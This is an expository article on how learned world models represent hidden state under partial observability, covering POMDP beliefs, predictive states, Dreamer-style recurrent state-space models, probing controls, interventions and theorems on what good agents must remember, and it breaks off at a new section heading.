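# Hidden State in Learned World Models: What Models Represent When They Cannot See Everything

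## Hidden state, belief and learned world models

In machine learning, a world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment, or the stream of observations coming from it, will evolve, often under given actions. Robots and game-playing agents use world models to try out actions before taking them, and video generators are world models of a looser sort. Almost all of them work from a limited view. A camera does not show the cup behind the cereal box, and a single video frame shows where a ball is without showing how fast it moves. The part of the world's true state that the current observation does not reveal is the *hidden state*. (Papers on recurrent neural networks also use this phrase for the network's own memory vector. That vector belongs to the model, and *latent* is the clearer name for it.)

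A model that predicts well from a limited view must carry some information about the hidden state from one moment to the next. Researchers need experiments to find out what information a trained model carries, because the numbers inside a neural network come without labels. They can compare their results with what an ideal observer would carry, which control theorists began to work out mathematically in the 1960s.

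### Partially observable decision processes

The usual formal setting is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, took it over from operations research and connected it to work in artificial intelligence. Their definition has six parts:

- a set of states $S$, the ways the world can be;
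- a set of actions $A$;
- transition probabilities $T(s,a,s')$, the chance that the world moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$;
- a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a set of observations $\Omega$;
- observation probabilities $O(s',a,o)$, the chance that the agent receives observation $o$ once action $a$ has brought the world to $s'$.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. "Partially observable" means that one observation does not determine the state. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in a large office building where many corridors look alike and the robot's sensors sometimes register a T-junction as an L-junction. If the robot reacts only to its current sensor readings, it must do the same thing in every place that looks the same.

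Facts that never change can also count as state. The floor plan of a building the robot has never entered is hidden from it, just as its own position is. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives the environment a separate symbol and has the agent infer it along with the state, but one can equally include the floor plan in $S$ without changing the theory.

The agent can base its actions only on its *history*, the full sequence of what it has observed and done so far. A history is awkward to act on because it gets longer at every step and most of it is irrelevant.

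### Belief and its update

The *belief* replaces the history with a probability distribution over the true states given that history, $b(s) = \Pr(s \mid \text{history})$. The word implies nothing about a mind. It names the result of a calculation, and the calculation needs only the previous belief, the latest action and the latest observation:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

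The sum applies the transition probabilities to the old belief to give the predicted probability of each state before the new observation arrives. The factor $O(s',a,o)$ then weights each state's probability by how likely that state makes the observation, following Bayes' rule, and the denominator rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

Suppose an object is either on the left or on the right, with equal probability at the start. A sensor reports its side and is correct 80% of the time. Between time steps, the object changes sides with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays where it is. The agent only watches, so we can ignore actions. The sensor reports "left" once and then stops reporting.

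| Event | Calculation | Belief in "left" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.50 |
| The sensor reads "left" | 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) | 0.80 |
| One step with no reading | 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 | 0.74 |
| Another step with no reading | 0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1 | 0.692 |

Each unseen step moves the belief a fifth of the remaining distance toward 0.5, so after ten steps it has fallen from 0.80 to about 0.53. The belief should fall because the object may have moved, and a model that stayed at 0.80 would be overconfident. If the object could not move, the belief should stay at 0.80 however many steps passed.

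Suppose the sensor comes back after one dark step, when the belief is 0.74. A second "left" reading raises it to 0.592 / 0.644, or 0.919. A "right" reading would instead lower it to about 0.416, slightly below even, because the older reading still counts, but less than the new one.

An agent can also learn from what it does not see. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a corridor of four cells, numbered from west to east, in which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. At either end of the corridor, a blocked move leaves the agent where it is. The agent is equally likely to start in any of the three non-goal cells. If it moves east and does not see the goal, its belief over the four cells becomes 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the belief becomes 0.100,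 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent is now probably at the eastern end, even though every cell it has seen looks the same.

### Why the belief is enough

Given the current state, the past has no further influence on the future. The probability of any sequence of future observations and rewards, under any plan of action, is therefore an average over the possible current states, weighted by the belief. Two histories that lead to the same belief give the same probabilities for future observations and rewards under any plan, so the same plan is best after both. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, express this in terms of value: the best return an agent can expect after a given history depends on that history only through the belief.

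To act well, an agent needs the whole distribution over states, not just the most likely state. If a correct guess about the object's side earns 1 point, a wrong guess loses 10, and waiting scores 0, then guessing "left" when its probability is 0.74 loses 1.86 points on average. At 0.919, the same guess gains about 0.11. "Left" is the most likely state in both cases, so an agent that stored only the most likely state could not tell when to guess and when to wait for another reading. Kaelbling and colleagues make the same point about a lost robot, which may do best to read a sign or look for a landmark before going anywhere.

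The result goes back to Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*. Bowyer (2021) reports in *Approximation Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs)* that Åström proved that controlling a process with incomplete information is equivalent to controlling one with complete information whose states are the probability distributions over the original states. Bowyer considers this the first appearance of what is now called belief space. Åström also showed that the lowest achievable cost with partial observations is at least the cost when the state is fully observed and at most the cost with no observations.

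The belief is sufficient for optimal action, but an agent may need much less. A belief covers every variable in the state, including those with no bearing on reward, and an agent can ignore these without losing any reward. Zhu calls a representation "control sufficient" if an agent that acts on it can do as well as one that acts on the full history. Such a representation can contain much less information than the belief.

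The other qualification is that computing with beliefs can be hard. The update itself is easy when there are few states and someone has written down $T$ and $O$. Finding the best action for every belief is much harder. According to *Belief-State Engine* (2026), the exact problem is PSPACE-hard over a finite horizon (at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory) and undecidable over an infinite one. For a robot with a camera, even the update is infeasible, because nobody can list the states of a kitchen or supply the transition probabilities. Engineers have long used approximations such as the Kalman filter, which stores a mean and a covariance and is exact when the dynamics are linear and the noise is Gaussian. It cannot represent the belief of Kaelbling and colleagues' robot, which puts nearly all the probability on the north-east corners of the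 fourth and seventh floors. Particle filters can, because they keep a set of guessed states, but they also need a model of the world to start from.

### Predictive state

A belief requires a list of hidden states, which a modeller has to choose. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) showed how to do without this list by describing the agent's situation using only the probabilities of what it could observe. A *test* is a sequence of actions paired with observations, and its prediction is the probability of those observations if the agent takes those actions. A *predictive state* is a set of such predictions from which one can compute the prediction for every other test.

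In the left-right example, a single number is enough. If the belief in "left" is $b$ just after a reading, the probability that the next reading will be "left" is $0.26 + 0.48b$, or 0.644 when $b$ is 0.80. Each number can be computed from the other, so they carry the same information, but only the belief is defined in terms of the object's location.

Littman and colleagues give the example of a line of five positions. The action "float" moves the system one position left or right at random, and "reset" sends it to the rightmost position. The observation is always 0, except that a reset from the rightmost position produces a 1. The chance of getting a 1 on the next reset is 1 straight after a reset, 0.5 after one or two floats, and 0.375 after three or four, and it falls towards 0.2 with more floats. No fixed window of recent observations can track this probability, because a long enough run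 of floats fills the window with identical entries. A model with such a window has a problem called *aliasing*, meaning that it gives two histories the same internal state although they call for different predictions. Two tests are enough, "reset now and see 1" and "float, then reset and see 1", but updating their probabilities takes a nonlinear rule. With linear rules, Littman and colleagues' procedure finds five tests, as many as there are positions. They prove that any environment with a finite POMDP has a linear predictive state with no more tests than the smallest such POMDP has states.

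They hoped that predictive states would also be easier to learn than POMDPs, because every entry refers to something observable, but they left the demonstration to later work. The idea is more immediately useful for studying trained networks, because most world models learn by predicting observations, and this training doesn't require them to represent the experimenter's list of states. If two states differ in a way that no future observation could show, a belief may keep them apart while a predictive state merges them. For example, a network makes no prediction error by failing to record the colour of a box that never comes back into view.

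### Remembered, inferred and undetermined information

Hidden facts differ in how the history bears on them, and they make different demands on a model.

*Remembered* information is something the agent saw earlier and no longer sees. For example, a robot passes a red box in the kitchen and goes into the hall. The colour of the box is now hidden, but an earlier frame contained it, so the model has to store the colour and keep it intact.

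*Inferred* information does not appear in any single observation, but the history of observations determines it, or nearly does. The standard example is a ball's velocity, which no single frame shows but which can be calculated from the ball's positions in two frames and the time between them. The model has to combine observations as well as store them, often using knowledge of how things move.

*Undetermined* information is information that the history does not determine. If someone tosses a coin and covers it before the camera can see how it landed, the correct belief assigns a probability of one half to each side. A model that always settles on heads has the wrong belief, even though it is right half the time. Perfect memory, which some maze benchmarks use as an upper bound, would not reveal how the coin landed.

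Many real cases combine memory, inference and uncertainty that can't be removed. In the left-right example, the 0.74 depends on a remembered reading and some inference about how often the object moves, and no observer with the same history could remove the remaining 0.26 of uncertainty. A low score on a hidden fact therefore means little unless we know what the ideal belief would have scored. Being right about the coin half the time is the best possible result, but being right about the colour of the box only half the time would be a failure of memory.

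### What a learned world model consists of

When nobody can specify the transition and observation probabilities, a neural network can learn a substitute for them from recorded experience. Zhu distinguishes models that predict the next observation directly, as many video predictors do, from models that predict in a compressed internal space. The second kind has two essential components with a vector between them.

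The *encoder* turns what the agent has observed into a *latent*, the vector or set of vectors that serves as the model's internal summary. Some encoders take in only the current observation, so their latents cannot hold information about anything that has left the view. Others take in the history, usually by computing each new latent from the previous latent, the last action and the new observation. The *dynamics model* predicts the next latent from the current latent and an action. Applying it repeatedly without new observations produces a *rollout*, and an agent can compare the rollouts of several plans before it acts. Many models add a *decoder* that turns latents into images or rewards.

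Like the Bayes update, the step-by-step encoder takes an old summary, an action and an observation and returns a new summary. Lambrechts and colleagues draw this parallel for recurrent networks and take it as a reason to look for beliefs inside them. The parallel establishes that the belief would be a suitable thing for such a network to compute, but not that training leads the network to compute it. Zhu writes that under partial observability a latent "may" approximate the belief or may encode other information that helps prediction, with no one-to-one match between latents and states. Accurate prediction in latent space doesn't prove much by itself, because an encoder that maps every history to the same constant makes the next latent perfectly predictable while retaining nothing about the world.

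### The recurrent state-space model

Much of the work on hidden state in agents concerns one design, the recurrent state-space model. Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced it with the planning agent PlaNet in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018) and kept it for the Dreamer agents that followed. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presents the third of these, DreamerV3, which learned more than 150 tasks with one fixed set of hyperparameters and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch.

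The design splits the latent in two. An ordinary recurrent network updates its memory by a fixed rule, which preserves information well but leaves no room for several possible futures. A model whose whole state is a fresh random draw at each step can represent several futures, but it has to push everything it remembers through the noise. Hafner and colleagues kept a path of each kind and found both crucial for successful planning. In the notation of *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024), a later paper that builds on DreamerV3, one time step runs as follows:

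- Memory: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$. The deterministic part $h_t$ absorbs the previous latent and the last action.
- Prior: $\hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$. From memory alone, the dynamics model gives a distribution for the stochastic part.
- Posterior: $z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$. The encoder gives a second distribution for it, this time with the current image $x_t$ as well.

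$h_t$ and $z_t$ form the model state, which other parts of the network use to reconstruct the image and predict the reward and whether the episode will continue. The model is trained to make these reconstructions and predictions accurate and to bring the prior and the posterior closer together, so it learns to anticipate the information the image will add. During a rollout there is no image, so the model uses the prior in place of the posterior.

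While a ball is in view, the image supplies its position to $z_t$, and the next update passes it into $h_{t+1}$. Once the ball rolls behind a wall, the image no longer shows where it is. Anything the model state still contains about the ball has come through $h$, the only route from the past to the present. The training objective has no term for hidden objects, so the model retains the ball's position only to the extent that it helps predict later images or rewards, such as the frame in which the ball comes out on the other side.

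The prior and posterior correspond roughly to the two steps of the Bayes update, prediction and then correction by an observation. However, they are distributions over codes the network has learned, which need not match any state of the world. The Bayes update also carries the entire distribution forward, while the recurrent state-space model draws one sample of $z_t$ and passes that on. With the left-right object, such a model might store something equivalent to 0.74 in $h$. It might instead represent the object as "left" in some rollouts and "right" in others, so that 0.74 appears only as a frequency across many rollouts. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns memory to the deterministic part and uncertainty to the stochastic part. This describes the design fairly, but finding where a trained network stores a given hidden fact requires inspecting the network.

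Researchers usually examine a world model's latents with a *probe*, a small separate model. They freeze the world model's weights and train the probe to predict a chosen quantity from the latents, such as the position of the ball behind the wall. If the probe predicts that quantity correctly on new examples, and suitable controls rule out other explanations, the latents contain information about it.

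## How to test whether a latent carries hidden state

A probe may find a ball's position in a latent only because the ball is visible in the current image. To establish that the model remembered the position, an experimenter has to show that the latent contains information about it beyond what the current observation reveals. Information theory gives an exact measure of this extra information.

### Hidden information

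Let $Z$ be the latent, $S$ the true state (or the particular hidden fact under study), $O$ the current observation and $H$ the history, which includes $O$. The hidden information in the latent is the conditional mutual information

$$I(Z;S\mid O)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(S\mid Z,O)}{p(S\mid O)}\right]$$

The formula compares the probabilities that two ideal forecasters assign to the true state. Both see the current observation, but only one also sees the latent. A result of one bit means that seeing the latent typically doubles that probability. If the observation alone determines $S$, both forecasters are already certain and the result is zero, whatever the latent contains.

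Replacing $Z$ with $H$ gives $I(H;S\mid O)$, which is how much an observer with perfect memory and unlimited computing power could learn about the hidden fact from the past. A model computes its latent from the history, sometimes with added random noise, and this cannot create information about the world. So $I(Z;S\mid O)$ cannot exceed $I(H;S\mid O)$.

In the left-right example, the sensor reads "left" and then one step passes without a reading. The current observation is blank, so a forecaster who sees only that gives each side a probability of 0.5. The history changes the probabilities to 0.74 and 0.26, and the information available is

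$$0.74\log_2\frac{0.74}{0.5}+0.26\log_2\frac{0.26}{0.5}\approx 0.17\text{ bits}$$

It would take one full bit of information to settle which side the object is on. The best possible guess is right 74% of the time. This guess is the most probable state under the exact belief. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) calls this rule the "Bayes-optimal decoder" because no other rule makes fewer errors. A probe that scores 74% therefore does as well as any probe can. If a probe kept scoring 80% on fresh trials, the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the experiment, such as a clue to the answer in the test data.

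### The belief as the target

Different latents can also give the same accuracy. Suppose half the trials have one unseen step after the reading and half have ten, and the blank observation doesn't show which.

| Case | Best accuracy | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|
| One unseen step | 74% | 0.173 bits |
| Ten unseen steps | 53% | 0.003 bits |
| Equal mix, latent stores the belief | 64% | 0.088 bits |
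| Equal mix, latent stores only the last reading | 64% | 0.054 bits |

A latent that stores only the last reading leads to the same guess as the ideal belief on every trial, so the two get the same accuracy. But an agent relying on that latent can't tell a fresh reading from a stale one, which it needs to do when a wrong guess has serious consequences. A probe trained to output the belief would show the difference.

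In a simulator with known probabilities, the experimenter can compute the exact belief $b$ at every step and train the probe so that its output $q$ matches it. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(b\,\|\,q)$, which is zero only when the two distributions agree. In most worlds with cameras nobody can compute $b$, but the true state is still on record, and the following identity makes it usable:

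$$\mathbb{E}_{S\sim b}[-\log_2 q(S)]=\mathbb{E}_{S\sim b}[-\log_2 b(S)]+D(b\,\|\,q)$$

The left side is the probe's average penalty, based on the probability it assigns to the true state. The first term on the right is uncertainty that no observer could remove, so the probe cannot change it. Training on true states with this logarithmic score therefore pushes the probe towards the belief $b$, even when $b$ is unknown. But without $b$, the experimenter cannot tell how much of the remaining penalty was avoidable.

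Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, used both targets. They trained small recurrent networks to predict reward in tasks modelled on mouse experiments, where an odour signals a coming reward and, in one version, no reward follows on 10% of trials. They computed the exact belief over 25 hidden states and used its score as the ceiling for decoding the true state. Decoders trained on the networks' activity came close to that ceiling.

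Even when a probe recovers the belief accurately from a latent, the network may not have computed that belief. If the latent merely copies its inputs, a powerful enough probe can work out the belief from the copy, a problem that Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) call a "readout fallacy" in *When sufficiency is insufficient*. They studied networks trained on tasks with a known posterior, such as tracking a drifting quantity through noisy measurements. They trained one probe to recover the whole posterior, cut into 200 to 300 bins, and another to recover the raw inputs. If a network had compressed its inputs into a belief, the first probe would succeed and the second would fail. The networks they studied had recoded their inputs without compressing them in this way. This distinction matters for the claim that a model computes a belief, but a copy of the past is enough to support the weaker claim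 that a latent carries hidden state.

### Baselines and controls

The most important baseline is a probe that receives only the current observation, because it guards against crediting memory with what the image shows. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) recommends comparing this baseline with a probe trained on the observation and the latent together. Comparing it with a probe on the latent alone can be misleading. Suppose a box is in view in nine frames out of ten, its colour is one of four equally common ones, and a latent records the colour only while the box is out of view. Counting lucky guesses, a probe on the current frame is right 92.5% of the time and a probe on the latent is right only 32.5% of the time, even though the latent holds information that the frame lacks. The combined probe would be right every time, 7.5 points better than the frame alone.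 With a logarithmic score, the difference between the combined probe and the baseline estimates the part of $I(Z;S\mid O)$ that probes of the chosen type can extract.

Hewitt and colleagues found that choosing conditional probing over plain subtraction changed a published conclusion about the language model RoBERTa. Plain subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already present in the input embeddings fades.

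The gain is only 7.5 points because nine frames in ten need no memory. Scoring only the frames in which the box is out of view makes the comparison 25% against 100%. It also avoids mistaking a high overall score for evidence of memory, since a model with no memory would score 92.5% over all frames. A stricter test uses pairs of episodes that end in the same frame after different pasts, so that they can't be told apart from that frame alone.

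Some facts are easy to guess because they rarely vary. In *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022), a constant guess about the maze walls scored 80.8%, and a probe on an untrained network did only slightly better. The problem is worse when a fact never varies. If every episode takes place in the same building, the probe can learn the floor plan from its training labels without using the latent.

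The untrained network in that benchmark added very little, but others can add more. A recurrent network with random weights still mixes each input into its memory, where traces of it can last for a long time. Hennig and colleagues' trained networks accounted for 61% and 67% of the variance of the belief in their two tasks, compared with 38% and 41% before training, so well over half of the apparent success was there before any learning. Untrained networks did better still as the number of units grew, as the theory of echo state networks (fixed random networks with a trained readout) predicts. Hennig and colleagues therefore also compared how the networks behaved over time. The exact belief takes longer to settle after an odour than after a reward, and the same was true of every trained network but not of the untrained ones.

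The untrained baseline's score depends on the kind of hidden fact being probed. Elsayed, Pham and Mahmood (2026), in *Streaming Recurrent Memory*, designed a recurrent unit that stores its inputs by a fixed rule, and probed it before any training, after delays of up to 500 steps. In most of their ten tasks, the probes could recover the hidden fact, such as which symbol had followed another. The probes failed on a shell game, where the answer is the result of a series of swaps. After training, the unit did well on that task too. Success on remembered information can therefore come almost entirely from the architecture, so success on inferred information is better evidence that the model has learned something.

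Training a probe on shuffled labels checks the experiment itself. Shuffling breaks the link between latents and labels, so the probe should do no better than a constant guess on new episodes. The shuffle should swap labels between whole episodes so that it exposes leaks between the training and test data. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so if frames from one episode end up in both sets, a probe can identify the episode and repeat its label, and it will succeed on shuffled labels as it does on real ones.

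A control task measures how much a probe can achieve by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the vectors of the language model ELMo. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same probes to predict those tags. A probe can learn random tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They call the part-of-speech accuracy minus the random-tag accuracy *selectivity*.

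| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe gains only a tenth of a point on the real task, but it can memorise most of the random task. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularise a probe, did not reliably help.

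If a hidden fact correlates with the time step or the room, a probe may predict it from a latent that encodes only the time step or the room. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models. Its probes predict whether patching in a state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could predict success partly from position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe that has learned only the position would do no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. All 50 probes at the layers studied beat the second control. An experiment on hidden objects could likewise shuffle labels among episodes at the same time step.

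*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because random tags make an unnatural task, for which the best model is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) notes that the representation can also help with the random task. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A high control score is therefore a reason to distrust a probe's accuracy, but it cannot show that the latent lacks the information.

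There is no single correct probe size. A probe that is too large may do the inference itself, for instance by calculating a velocity from two stored positions, and one that is too small may miss information that the model stores in a nonlinear form. Reporting the probe and control scores at several sizes shows how much the conclusion depends on probe size. The probe should also receive the latent from only one moment, because a probe given several successive latents can combine them to recover information that the model did not carry forward.

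If the exact belief cannot be computed, the experimenter can estimate the best possible score by training a separate network to predict the hidden fact from the full history. This avoids faulting the model for missing information that the history never revealed. The separate network may be imperfect, so its score can fall below the true maximum, and a probe may occasionally beat it.

### Visible variables in Breakout and Pong

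Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two world models of Atari games. IRIS turns each frame into 16 discrete tokens and predicts the following tokens with a transformer. DIAMOND generates the next frame by diffusion, a process that removes noise step by step. The probes looked for the ball's position, the paddles' positions and, in Breakout, the score, with the true values taken from the game's memory. These are the best results of linear probes on Breakout, as $R^2$, the share of variance explained:

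| Source | Ball, horizontal | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | 0.9989 | 0.9998 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.9994 | 1.0000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

Probes recover the paddle's position and the score almost perfectly from both models' latents, but they do the same from the raw pixels of a single frame. The current observation determines both values, so $I(Z;S\mid O)$ is close to zero and no probe result could have shown any memory of them.

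The pixel probe did worse than a constant guess on the ball, but that doesn't show the ball was hidden. The ball is visible in the frame, and a linear probe is bad at finding a small moving object among raw pixels. A fairer baseline is IRIS's tokenizer, which processes each frame separately and already reaches 0.83. The transformer, the only part of IRIS that can combine frames, raises this to 0.85. Random-network and shuffled-label controls both scored below zero, but they would have done so whether or not the models had any memory, because neither control removes the information in the frame. Zhang interprets the transformer's small gain as a division of labour in which the transformer handles change over time, and acknowledges that single-frame probes may miss such structure. The ball's velocity would have been a better test, because no single frame shows it.

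The same experiment shows that a probe can be too simple to detect information a layer carries. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe scored −0.27 on the ball's horizontal position, while a nonlinear one scored 0.91.

### Interventions

A model may carry information that has no effect on its predictions, so experimenters change the latent and check whether the predictions change. Suppose a ball is behind a wall, and a probe has found a direction in the latent that corresponds to the ball's height. The experimenter shifts the latent along that direction, toward greater height, and runs a rollout with no new observations. If the ball comes out higher by the expected amount and the rest of the scene stays the same, the model uses that part of the latent as the ball's height.

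Zhang moved IRIS's internal states along the probes' directions and found that larger shifts produced larger changes in the model's predictions, with correlations of at least 0.96. This doesn't show that those directions are special, because pushing a network's state further in almost any direction tends to change its output more. To show that they are, Zhang would need to compare the results with shifts of the same length in random directions, which the paper does not report, or check that the predicted ball moved the right way.

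In *Reading the Room*, Aadithiyan (2026) tested whether a small version of DreamerV3 keeps a running record of its own recent surprise, which reflects the model's past performance rather than the state of the world. Removing the relevant direction from the recurrent memory lowered the probe's reading by 0.586, far more than removing any of 50 random directions did. Because large artificial edits can put a network into states it never reaches by itself, Aadithiyan also replaced the component along that direction with its value from another real state, which lowered the reading by 0.761.

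These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The probe reads the same direction that the edit removes, so its reading was bound to change at once. The effect lasted into later steps, fading at about the rate the probe's own memory would suggest. This is better evidence, because the model's dynamics had to carry the effect there. The experiment also measured the model's next-step prediction error, which the probe's reading does not show. The error did not clearly change in any of five training runs, and Aadithiyan concludes that the direction is not what makes short-term prediction accurate.

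A failed intervention is also ambiguous. The model may store a second copy of the fact elsewhere in the latent, so that editing one copy changes nothing.

### History bypass

Checking a model's predictions can't replace probing its latent. A model that correctly predicts the colour of a box as it comes back into view must have kept the colour somewhere, but not necessarily in the latent.

Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Belief States for World Models*, distinguish three designs. A *stateless* model predicts the next observation directly from the history. A *leaky* model produces a latent but also gives the predictor the history. A *strict* model gives the predictor only the latent and the action. They prove that a leaky model can predict perfectly with an empty latent by setting the latent to a constant and letting the predictor use the history. They call this history bypass.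 The recurrent state-space model of PlaNet and the first three Dreamers is strict by construction, while Gao and colleagues class Dreamer 4, which conditions on all its past latents, as leaky.

In a strict model, good prediction does constrain the latent. A strict model that aliases two histories must get at least one of the predictions wrong. Gao and colleagues also prove a version for imperfect models:

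$$I(o_{t+1};h_t\mid \hat s_t,a_t)\le\varepsilon$$

Here $h_t$ is the history, $\hat s_t$ the latent, $a_t$ the action and $o_{t+1}$ the next observation. The left side measures how much the history could still add to the prediction once the latent is known. The right side, $\varepsilon$, is the average divergence between the correct prediction and the model's prediction from that latent.

The experimenter has to evaluate each latent separately and then average the results. Suppose that after the left-right object takes one unseen step, a model stores "left" or "right" at random with the probabilities of the belief, then predicts whatever it stored. Averaged over many draws, its predictions match the belief. But someone who saw a single stored "left" could give that side a probability of only about 0.62, so one latent carries about 0.04 of the 0.17 bits. An experimenter who averaged the predictions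 first would wrongly conclude that no information was missing.

The guarantee also covers only the next observation. The latent can omit a colour that will matter in ten steps without affecting $\varepsilon$ now. Extending the guarantee to later observations requires accurate transitions from one latent to the next, which is one reason to test rollouts as well as single steps.

To enforce strict mediation in language models, Gao and colleagues made the latent a list of facts in text and removed the history from the prompt before the prediction stage. No gradient can pass through discrete text, so they trained the model by reinforcement learning, sampling several latents for each history and rewarding those that led to accurate predictions. They tested it on TextWorld, a generator of text adventures, and ScienceWorld, a simulator of science tasks, both of which describe only part of the world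 at each step. The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and false facts. For the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, on the harder TextWorld cases:

| Design | Next observation | Facts in the latent |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky | 0.693 | 0.425 |
| Strict | 0.706 | 0.531 |

The two designs predict about equally well, but the strict latent contains more of the relevant facts, as the theory suggests. In nine-step TextWorld rollouts, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.210 for the facts in its latent with the strict design and 0.106 with the leaky one. Even the strict score is low. The largest gain in single-step latents, 57% on hard ScienceWorld cases, is harder to interpret because the strict model also predicted observations about twice as well there (0.728 against 0.356).

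Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about hidden state. The leaky and strict models differed in their training method as well as in their access to the history. The score for the latent also counts only the facts needed to describe the next observation, so a latent that stores something about a room the player won't enter until later scores no higher for it. A drawback of strict mediation itself is that the predictor cannot retrieve a fact from the history if the encoder leaves it out of the latent.

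### A test procedure

1. Choose a hidden fact that varies between episodes. Mark the steps at which the current observation does not reveal it, and note whether the agent saw it earlier or would have to infer it.
2. Find the ceiling before probing the model. Compute the exact belief if the simulator allows it, and otherwise train a supervised network on the full history. If the ceiling is hardly better than the current observation alone, choose another fact, because no result on this one could be informative.
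3. List everything the model carries from one step to the next. If its predictor can reread old frames or old latents, either block that route or limit the claim to the part being probed.
4. Divide the data by episode. On the marked steps only, train one probe on the current observation and another on the observation plus the latent, using a logarithmic score and several probe sizes. Encode the observation well enough that the first probe can find what is plainly visible.
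5. Repeat with an untrained copy of the model, and again with labels shuffled between episodes at the same time step. The untrained copy shows how much of the gain comes from the architecture. The shuffled labels should give no gain.
6. Divide the gain from the latent by the gain available at the ceiling. In the left-right example, a latent that adds 0.12 bits has kept about 70% of the 0.173 bits available.
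7. To claim that the model uses the fact, replace the relevant part of the latent with its value from another episode and run a rollout. The predictions should change in the way the new value implies, and equally large changes in random directions should not have the same effect.

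## Theory: what good performance forces an agent to remember

An agent that has the belief has everything it needs from the past to act well. This doesn't imply that every agent that acts well has a belief, or anything like one. The classical proofs show how to build a good controller from beliefs, but they don't rule out good controllers built another way. Some tasks need no memory at all. For example, a robot rewarded for driving straight ahead doesn't need to remember the rooms it passes.

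In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it, but they proved much less. As Richens, Abel and colleagues point out in *General agents contain world models* (2025), the theorem yields only a deterministic policy, which counts as a "model" even if it assigns the same action to every state. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* describes a repaired version by John Wentworth for a regulator with imperfect knowledge. If the regulator maximises expected utility and uses no unnecessary randomness, its action is a function of its belief. But that function can be constant, so the regulator may still take the same action whatever it believes.

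More recent theorems establish stronger results by requiring more of the agent. It must do well on a family of tasks chosen so that an agent without the relevant knowledge would fail some of them.

### Fully observed worlds

Richens and colleagues start with a world in which the agent always sees the current state. The world has finitely many states, every state is reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent receives goals, each of which is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then pressing a switch. The number of subgoals is the goal's depth. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

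Suppose that pushing a certain door opens it with probability 0.3, after which it swings shut. An experimenter asks the agent to press a blue or red button and then push the door 20 times. The agent succeeds if it pressed blue and the door opens at most $k$ times, or if it pressed red and the door opens more than $k$ times. When $k$ is 5, red succeeds with probability 0.58, so an optimal agent presses red. When $k$ is 6, blue succeeds with probability 0.61, so the agent presses blue. The choice switches between 5 and 6 openings out of 20, so the experimenter concludes, without watching the door, that it opens about 30% of the time.

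Asking the same kind of question about every state, action and next state recovers the whole transition function. If $P$ is a true transition probability and $\hat P$ the recovered one, then

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $\delta=0.1$ and $n=101$, the error for the door is at most 0.068, and deeper goals give a tighter bound. But Richens and colleagues also prove that if an optimal agent's goals all concern the next state, its policy gives no information about the transition probabilities.

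They also tested the method on agents trained in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The proof requires that the agent can return to the door and know it has done so. When part of the state is hidden, the agent may not know where it is, and its chance of success becomes an average over all the states that fit what it has seen. The point where its choice flips then no longer identifies a single transition probability. Two different hidden mechanisms can also produce the same observations. Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent would have to learn about the hidden state to be equally flexible.

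### Bets on observations

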